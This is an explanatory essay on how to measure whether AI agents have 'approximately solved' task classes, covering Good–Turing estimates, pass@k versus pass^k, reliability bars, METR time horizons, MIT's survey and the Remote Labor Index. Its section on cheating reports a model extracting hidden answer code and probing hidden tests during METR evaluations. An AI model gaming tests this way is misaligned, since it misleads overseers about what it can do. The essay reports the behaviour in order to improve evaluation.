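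If 120 of 1,000 sampled requests are of a kind seen only once, about 12% of future requests will be of kinds not yet seen. Each of those 120 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999. A request picked at random from the sample therefore has a 12% chance of being unlike all the others, and the next request has about the same chance of being new. With a sample this size, chance alone could easily move the estimate by two or three percentage points.

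Suppose the agent's solved share on the kinds of task in the sample is 70%, weighted by requests. Those kinds cover about 88% of future requests, so the overall solved share is 62% if the agent can do none of the unseen kinds and 74% if it can do all of them. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because people have had less reason to build or test agents for tasks that seldom come up.

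The estimate depends on three assumptions:

- **The requests are a random sample, drawn independently.** If one user makes the same odd request four times in an afternoon, a kind that should count as seen once counts as seen four times, and the estimate comes out too low. Sampling one request per user reduces this problem.
- **Future work has the same mix of tasks.** In the United States, Anthropic found, tax questions were about eight times as common on April 14, 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in February would miss much of this work.
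- **The classes stay the same.** Splitting them more finely produces more kinds that appear only once, so a Good–Turing estimate applies only to the grain at which someone made it.

Even when the assumptions hold, the method doesn't show how many kinds of task are missing. The unseen 12% might consist of 200 kinds or 200,000. If the sample comes from AI logs, the estimate covers future requests to AI, so it again leaves out the tasks people don't bring to AI.

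Outsiders can't apply the method to Anthropic's published data, because the data leave out the kinds of request that appear only once. To protect privacy, Anthropic removes any category with fewer than 15 conversations, or fewer than 500 for groups based on users' own requests. Nearly all the tasks in February 2026 had appeared before, but that can't replace the missing count, because Anthropic sorts conversations into tasks that O*NET already lists, so a new kind of request gets an old label. Anthropic could solve this by publishing the number of one-off requests at a stated level of detail, which would reveal nothing about any of them.

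### Rare events in automated driving

Driverless-car engineers met this problem years before anyone tested office agents. Koopman (2018), a specialist in the safety of these cars, compared two imaginary cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once every million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. Each car drives a billion test miles, and its engineers fix every problem they see.

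| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises overall, before fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| What a billion test miles reveal | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1% of the kinds |
| Result of the fixes | With luck, all the problems are gone | 1.01 million miles between surprises |

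The failure rates are identical at the start, so the engineers can't use them to work out which situation they are in. They can use the Good–Turing estimator instead, which is based on how many surprises are the only one of their kind. In a billion miles, each car meets about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost none of the surprises would be the only one of their kind. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be, so roughly 99% of future surprises would be of kinds the engineers had never seen. Developers of agents could run the same check on their failure reports. If nearly every failure is one of a kind, fixing them one by one will achieve very little.

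Koopman's calculation assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of the argument, he accepts that engineers can do better by inferring whole classes of unusual situations from the ones they have seen. He warns only that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not be enough. The crucial question is therefore how far a fix carries over to related cases, and we can't answer it from the calculation.

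Another approach does without the shape of the tail. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), complain that people talk about the "long-tail challenge" without formally defining it, and argue that what matters is how rare the critical events are. If p is the probability that a piece of data contains such an event, they define its rarity as

r = −log₁₀(p)

An event that occurs once in a thousand samples has a rarity of 3, and one that occurs once in a million has a rarity of 6. The same scale works for task classes. "Fix a failing test", at 5% of requests, has a rarity of 1.3. If that class is split into 50 equally common narrower classes, each has a rarity of 3.

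Liu and Feng use this definition to explain why rare events are hard to learn. During training, a model estimates from each batch of data how to adjust its parameters. Suppose the adjustments from ordinary driving cancel out on average, so that only critical events carry a useful signal, and that ordinary and critical data produce adjustments of about the same size. Liu and Feng prove that an estimate from all the data then has at least 10^r times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary data, or at least a million times at a rarity of 6. Training only on critical events would remove most of this noise, but someone first has to decide which events are critical and find enough of them.

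The two conditions are strong, but Liu and Feng say they need to hold only roughly, and mostly early in training. The result applies less directly to language models, which can learn skills from common tasks and use them on rare ones. Liu and Feng see better generalisation as a possible solution, since people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

Rare events also make progress hard to verify. *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the abstract of a study that calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety statistically. Liu and Feng put the distance at hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had passed 100 million miles without a human driver by late 2025 and reported far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Those miles provide a lot of evidence about injuries but little about deaths, because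 Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each person killed on the road.

Waymo's results suggest that a car can become safer than human drivers before its engineers have seen every kind of surprise. One likely reason is that slowing down or stopping is a reasonable response to many things a car doesn't recognise. However, Tech Brew (2026) still called such surprises a barrier to widespread use, and the head of May Mobility, another driverless-car company, gave the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball.

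## Setting the bar for "approximately solved"

A task class counts toward the solved share only if agents do it well enough. Defining "well enough" requires choosing a success rate, a standard of quality, a number of attempts, a way of checking the result and a cost limit. Changing any of these can move a task class into or out of the tail even if the agent stays the same.

The forum reply that makes the claim about shrinking tails implies that agents should do the task quite reliably, given several attempts and no human feedback. This bar doesn't specify how many attempts they get, how often they must succeed or how much they may spend. It also assumes that agents can recognise their own successes, since otherwise they can't tell which attempt to submit.

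### Success rate and quality

The success rate an agent needs depends on what happens when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Some failures also do far more harm than others. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% has a good average, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately. A bar can likewise include a separate limit on harmful errors, such as unauthorised payments.

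The pass mark can change the measured success rate more than the choice of agent does. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks written by experts, in codebases the agents didn't know, and awarded partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 earned at least 40% of the credit in 83% of its runs, but full credit in only 26.6%. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 78% and 23.4%. Whether partial work is useful depends on the task, since half a literature search saves someone time but a bug fix that still crashes may not.

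The agent also has to know what the standard is. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring program checked, without making the tasks trivial. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the original failures therefore came from agents misjudging what the testers wanted.

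### Several attempts

Two measures describe how an agent does over several attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@3 of 99.9% and a pass^3 of 72.9%. Pass@3 matters to someone who can ask for three versions and keep a good one, while someone who needs the same job done right three days in a row should look at pass^3.

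The formulas apply to a single task, so they can give badly wrong answers if you plug in an average over many tasks. For example, two agents can both average 90% success over ten tasks. An "even" agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a "split" agent always completes nine tasks and never completes the tenth.

| | Even agent | Split agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
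| pass@3, averaged over the tasks | 99.9% | 90% |
| pass^3, averaged over the tasks | 72.9% | 90% |

Retries remove nearly all of the even agent's failures, as long as something can identify the successful attempts. They don't help the split agent, so its user should give the tenth task to a person.

A single run of each task isn't enough to tell the two agents apart, because either might complete nine out of ten. Over repeated runs, the split agent will fail the same tasks every time, whereas the even agent has only a 10% chance of failing a task again on the next run. Testers should therefore publish the number of successes for each task as well as the average. Rabanser and colleagues summarise these counts by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each one. Over many runs, the split agent would score 1 and the even agent 0.64. An agent that failed everything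 would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Real agents perform consistently across repeated runs on some tasks and inconsistently on others. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on one group of analytical tasks. It must have completed each of those tasks either three times or not at all, so retries would have gained nothing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, of 24 tasks that passed at least once in repeated runs, only 12 passed every time.

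*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k in a test of customer service in which a language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow the company's rules, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Researchers already used pass@k for programming, where tests can identify a working program among several attempts. Customer service needs consistency, because each customer expects the right answer the first time. GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have got a core of tasks right nearly every time.

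The two notations are easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8", which would mean it failed three quarters of the tasks even with eight tries.

If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures as

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose seven of ten runs succeed. There are 120 ways to choose three runs. In 35 of them all three runs are successes, so pass^3 is about 29%. In only one of them are all three failures, so pass@3 is about 99%.

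The gap between the measures was still large in 2026. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 was only nine points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but completed just 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts and 11% all 20 times.

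The choice of measure can even change which agent looks better, as it does on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which gave each agent five runs per task.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit all five times | 9 | 15 |

Someone who can check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5, and someone who needs the first attempt to be right may prefer GPT-6 Astra.

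Counting only first successes also misses a common kind of progress. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a small model on recordings of a stronger agent at work and tested it eight times on each task. Training on about the first 16,000 tokens of each recording instead of the first 4,000 barely changed the number of tasks it solved at least once, from 24 to 26, but raised the number it solved at least six times from four to nine. If other agents improve in the same way, much of the progress from the tail to "approximately solved" comes from agents becoming reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally.

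### Who checks the result

Without outside feedback, retries help only when the agent notices its own failures. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, never throws away a good result, and tries again whenever it notices a failure, up to three attempts in all.

| Share of its failures that the agent notices | Success rate after up to three attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Half | 94.7% |
| All | 99.9% |

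If it notices half its failures, about 5% of users still get a bad result, nearly always one that the agent believes is fine.

How well agents recognise failure depends on the kind of work. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, newer models were generally better at rating their successes above their failures. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and working with files, newer models were not noticeably better, and some of the newest were worse. The assumption behind the forum reply's bar is therefore safer for structured customer service than for open-ended research.

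An outside check avoids this problem, but it has to examine the final records. Li, Ko and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so a polite closing message or a list of successful commands didn't show that the job was done. A run passes their benchmark only if the final records contain all the required changes and no others. Each attempt also starts from a fresh copy of the records. A company can't start over like this after it has paid a refund, so a high pass@20 on this benchmark doesn't mean that 20 tries would be acceptable in practice.

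Telling an agent that it has failed is also a form of help. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 only whether it had failed and allowed up to five retries, the share of tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 36% to 50%. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, the share was 63%. A bar that rules out human feedback should exclude the 50% and 63% results, unless an automatic check in the real job would give the agent the same information.

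Checkers can also be wrong. If a checker rejects one correct result in ten, even a perfect agent will score 90%. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions.

### Cost limits

Without a cost limit, "several attempts" could mean thousands. The limit should cover everything spent on a task, including failed attempts and checking, because a cheap agent that needs many retries may cost more than a person. Testers also need to say what happens when a run reaches the limit. Khanal and colleagues, for example, allowed each run 120,000 tokens of input, a limit that mainly stops stuck agents but could also stop one that is slowly succeeding.

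More spending doesn't always bring better results. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 engineering simulation tasks. A simple scaffold had a higher pass@3 than the established OpenHands scaffold for five of six models, and it cost less for all six.

### How many runs are enough

An agent that fails 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. The usual standard rules out a failure rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so an agent with 30 clean runs could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%. For n clean runs, the highest failure rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large.

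| Runs, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Many reliability studies use three or five runs per task, which can't show that an agent does any particular task 95% of the time but can still give useful averages. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with two scaffolds and three runs per task, giving 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, the average success rate on a single run fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The study defines pass^k, but its tables report single-run success and partial credit,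 so they don't show how many tasks the models completed in all three runs.

Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster than the product rule predicts. That conclusion depends on their assumption that long tasks are about four times the length of short ones. By their own categories, the longest tasks take people at least 24 times as long as the shortest. At a constant failure rate per minute of human time, DeepSeek V3's success rate would fall from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 17% or less on the longest, but it actually scored 79.8% on the longest.

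A claim that an agent never solves a task should also state the number of runs. A task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs (0.9^8). In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then solved seven of the 83 at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. The paper doesn't treat these seven as newly solved, because the original agent might have solved as many with more runs. Even 30 runs without a success are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%.

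The counts so far concern a single task, but a bar for a task class also has to cover tasks nobody has tested. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If testers try M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

(variance between tasks + average of p(1 − p) ÷ N) ÷ M

where p is the agent's true success rate on a task. More runs per task reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more tasks reduce the whole expression. Take a class in which the agent always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth. With 300 runs to spend, testing ten tasks 30 times each gives a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, but testing 300 tasks once each brings it down to 1.7. Testers should spend most of their runs on different tasks and repeat a smaller sample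 to see whether failures recur. Neither more runs nor more tasks can make up for a list with the wrong mix of tasks.

### When an agent cheats

The rules for scoring unusual runs can affect a result more than anything else. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

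| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this rule puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

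Counting cheating as failure is the best rule for deciding whether agents have solved a task, because a real job rarely comes with a hidden answer to find. This rule may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers should publish that wording along with their scoring rule.

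### A bar written out in full

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also recommends reporting recurring failures, how severe they are and whether the agent recovers from them. A complete bar for one task class, with illustrative limits, might read as follows:

The task class is fixing one failing test in a Python project. The testers draw 300 requests for such a fix at random from the past year, at most one per user, and give each to the agent once. A run succeeds if the failing test and all other tests pass, including some that the agent can't see, and an engineer who reads the change would accept it without edits. Within a run, the agent can run the visible tests and try as often as it likes, but it submits one result and gets no help or feedback from people. A run fails if it costs more than $5,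 takes more than an hour, or if the agent deletes or weakens a test or looks for hidden answers. The testers publish the number of runs with such tampering or searching, and what the result would be if they counted as successes. Agents have approximately solved the class if at most 8 of the 300 runs fail and no run changes anything outside the project. The testers then run a random 30 of the tasks nine more times each and publish how many the agent completes always, sometimes and never, with a description of every failure.

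The limit of eight failures supports a claim that the agent succeeds more than 95% of the time on requests like these. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass only about 3% of the time, while one at 98% would pass about 85% of the time. The condition about changes outside the project is weaker than it looks, because even if none occur in 300 runs, they could still happen in nearly 1% of cases.

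## Reading the published measurements

In autumn 2025, the best AI models passed about 70% of the hour-and-a-half tasks in a survey by MIT's FutureTech research group, 47.6% of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval and 2.5% of those in the Remote Labor Index. METR's time horizon, the fourth widely cited series, is a task length instead of a percentage. Whether any of the four shows a shrinking tail depends on which tasks it covers and what counts as a pass.

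### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the agent picks out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In one of the longest, it rewrites a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster, which takes a person eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as a task's length. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

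Each agent then tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 50%. With a larger β, that chance falls faster as tasks get longer.

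GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For 2024 models alone, it doubled every 143 days. Later estimates include 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, if runs in which the model cheated count as failures.

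A 50% success rate is too low for most uses, so Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. These horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which would put o3's between 18 and 28 minutes. They doubled every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons.

One criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. To test this, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The trend may therefore hold for messier work even if the measured horizon overstates the length of messy tasks that agents can complete.

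The time horizon also depends on whose time is measured. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes to its code as the people who maintained it, and that the agents' results matched the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 110 minutes might take a maintainer 6 to 22 minutes. A company that reads the horizon as its own employees' time could therefore expect far too much of the agents.

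Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, has since listed weaknesses of the method. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so he warns against reading much into a small difference between two models. Horizons also vary by field, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for its software tasks.

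Kwa trusts the 80% horizon less than the 50% one because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. A new version does equally well on short tasks and better on long ones, so the curve flattens and the 50% horizon rises to 130 minutes. The 80% horizon could then fall to about 15 minutes, even though the new version is no worse at anything. Kwa thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no scoring errors.

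The suite also has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest agents precisely. It had few that take people more than two hours, and many of those had no human timings. Once an agent passes most of these long tasks, there is little data to show where its success rate drops to 50%. The upper end of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval, 40 hours, is longer than any task in the original suite. Kwa still stands by the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months, and considers it more important than any single model's horizon.

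### Estimating task length without timing people

METR's timings took more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of skilled work. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid repeating this for each new benchmark by inferring how long a task would take a person from which models fail it. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers:

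chance of success = σ(a × (θ − b))

The model's ability is θ, the task's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues fitted these values to results from METR's tasks and several other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, they found that *b* rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a person takes. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder should take a person about 11.5 times as long. The fitted line also predicts human times for tasks that nobody has timed.

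On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, 92.3% of the predicted times were between half and twice the time taken by the first people to solve the puzzle. The best models had a 50% success rate on tasks predicted to take people about two hours, and that length doubled roughly every six months, close to METR's result.

This supports METR's trend, but the check is only partly independent, because the conversion from difficulty to hours comes from METR's own tasks. It also works only where tasks that take people a long time are hard for models. If a skilled musician can write down a tune in five minutes and every model fails, BRIDGE will estimate that the job takes a long time. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench puzzles that no model solved, because their difficulty is hard to estimate, so the check covers only tasks that at least one model can solve.

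### MIT's survey of text tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered much more of the economy. The researchers used GPT-4 to find tasks in the O*NET database on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and about 63% qualified. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of about 150 words each that included all the necessary information. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words.

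People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks or implausible time estimates.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers |
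|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher | Usable without edits, at least minimally sufficient | 60% |
| 8 or higher | At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% |

These figures include old and small models. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate at the lowest of the three bars rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

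More surprisingly, task length had little effect. Mertens and colleagues measure this effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.27, which reduces a 60% success rate to 53.4%. The next table compares their curve for all models with o3's curve in METR's tests, reconstructed from o3's 110-minute horizon and an 80% horizon one fifth as long.

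| Human time for the task | Success in MIT's survey, all models | Success on METR's tasks, o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 22% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 7% |

The two studies' curves happen to meet at about an hour, so comparing only one-hour tasks would suggest that the studies agree, but their results for week-long tasks are completely different.

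If a task class counts as approximately solved at a success rate of 95% or more, an overall success rate of 60% in this survey could mean that models have solved anywhere from none of the classes to about 60% of them. The researchers collected only one or two examples of each O*NET task, and five models answered each example once. That is too few runs to tell whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks.

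If progress continues at the same pace, Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will give minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time. The range is 85% to 96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for better answers. The low end of the first range corresponds to a very long task with a 44% success rate in spring 2024. The best models gained 0.411 in log-odds a year, so five and a half years would add about 2.26 and raise the rate to 88%. The researchers regard these projections as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Even at the projected rates, many tasks would fall short of 95%.

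### Two speeds from the same data

Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task the best models could handle doubled every 2.7 months, but that the failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. Both figures describe the same answers from the same models, though progress looks much faster in the first.

The slope of −0.27 means that the log-odds fall by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length. Doubling the length is 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so it lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × 0.27, or 0.081. The best models gained 0.411 a year, or about 0.034 a month. At that rate, they made up for a doubling in length in 0.081 ÷ 0.034, or 2.4 months. The published figure is 2.7 months because the slope for the best models alone was slightly steeper, at −0.308.

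To halve its failure rate on a task from 40% to 20%, an agent must raise its success rate from 60% to 80%. This increases the log-odds of success from 0.405 to 1.386, a gain of 0.981, which takes about 2.4 years at 0.411 a year.

On a curve this flat, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a gain of two points doubles the task length at which a model has a given success rate. The next table applies one year's gain of 0.411 to MIT's curve and to one as steep as METR's, for a model that starts at 60% on one-hour tasks.

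| | Flat curve (slope −0.308) | Steep curve (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on ten-hour tasks at the start | 52% | 17% |
| Success on one-hour tasks a year later | 69% | 69% |
| Length with 60% success a year later | 22 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Doubling time for length | 2.7 months | 18 months |

A user with one-hour tasks would notice the same improvement in both cases. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They point out that if the curve were almost flat, models could improve very little and still have a very short doubling time. MIT's 2.7 months and METR's 207 days are both doubling times for task length, but comparing them doesn't show that models are improving faster at office work than at software.

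### Steep or flat?

Mertens and colleagues use the term "crashing waves" for the pattern with a steep curve, where models fail at nearly all tasks of a certain length and soon afterwards succeed at nearly all of them. When the curve is flat, models improve gradually at all tasks, which the paper calls "rising tides". The difference bears on the disagreement about whether AI's benefits arrive gradually or in jumps.

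When the MIT team refitted METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope in their own data. The difference is probably larger for individual models, because fitting one curve to models as different as GPT-2 and o3 would flatten it. An 80% horizon one fifth as long as the 50% horizon implies a slope of about −2. In the MIT data, the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper than the pooled curve.

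Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that modern models nearly always pass, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more, since METR's are mostly technical problems with definite answers.

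The subject alone can't be the reason, though, because the MIT slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, hardly different from the average. The required output is a more likely cause. In the MIT survey, tasks that take a person 20 minutes and tasks that take 20 hours were both given as short descriptions and needed answers of at most 700 words, so a model had about as many chances to make a mistake in either. On METR's longer tasks, the agent has to take many actions that depend on earlier ones, so the product rule lowers its chance of success more.

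The MIT team replies that the limit seldom mattered, because 84% of the answers were under 600 words, and that workers had confirmed the examples were realistic. The answer lengths show that the models had room to write more, but not that a few hundred words can replace 20 hours of work with files and colleagues. The team acknowledges that its tasks leave out opening and editing files, using software and going back and forth with other people.

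The Remote Labor Index requires complete products and also finds no fall in success with length, so short answers can't be the whole explanation either. Its projects range from sound effects to house plans, and the kind of work seems to matter more than the hours. Liu and colleagues likewise found flatter curves on GDPval than on METR's tasks. Willette and colleagues' study of long lists comes closest to a clean test. It changed only the amount of work, and accuracy fell sharply as the amount grew. Length therefore probably matters a great deal within one kind of agent work, while differences between kinds hide the effect in a mixed collection.

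Even METR's curve describes a fairly slow wave. With a slope of −2, a task goes from 20% to 80% success when the horizon grows 25-fold (about 4.6 doublings). That takes 2.6 years at 207 days per doubling, or 1.8 years at the faster rate of 143 days. At MIT's rate it would take 6.7 years. On either curve, a company would see agents improve at a job for well over a year before they became good at it, although a job that requires 99% success could still become worth automating quite suddenly near the end.

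### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It uses 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and took them a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours. The median price was $200. The index excludes physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and projects whose results take a long time to judge.

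An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

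When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The latest figures come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site about the leaderboard of November 10. Scale Labs doesn't publish intervals for these rates, so the intervals below are calculated from the number of projects.

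| Leader | Date | Projects completed, out of 240 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 38 | 15.8% | 12% to 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99 | 41.3% | 35% to 48% |

The intervals don't overlap, so the choice of projects can't explain the rise. It could easily explain smaller differences, such as the one-project gap between Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), which ranked second and third in November.

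Fable 5's rate was originally 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. If Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The leaderboard now lists 15.8%.

Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in the July results had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each product, and the first revised it. The Center argues that a weak set-up would understate what the models can do. The change is reasonable for measuring current agents,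 but the leaderboard still has the older models' original scores, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the models themselves.

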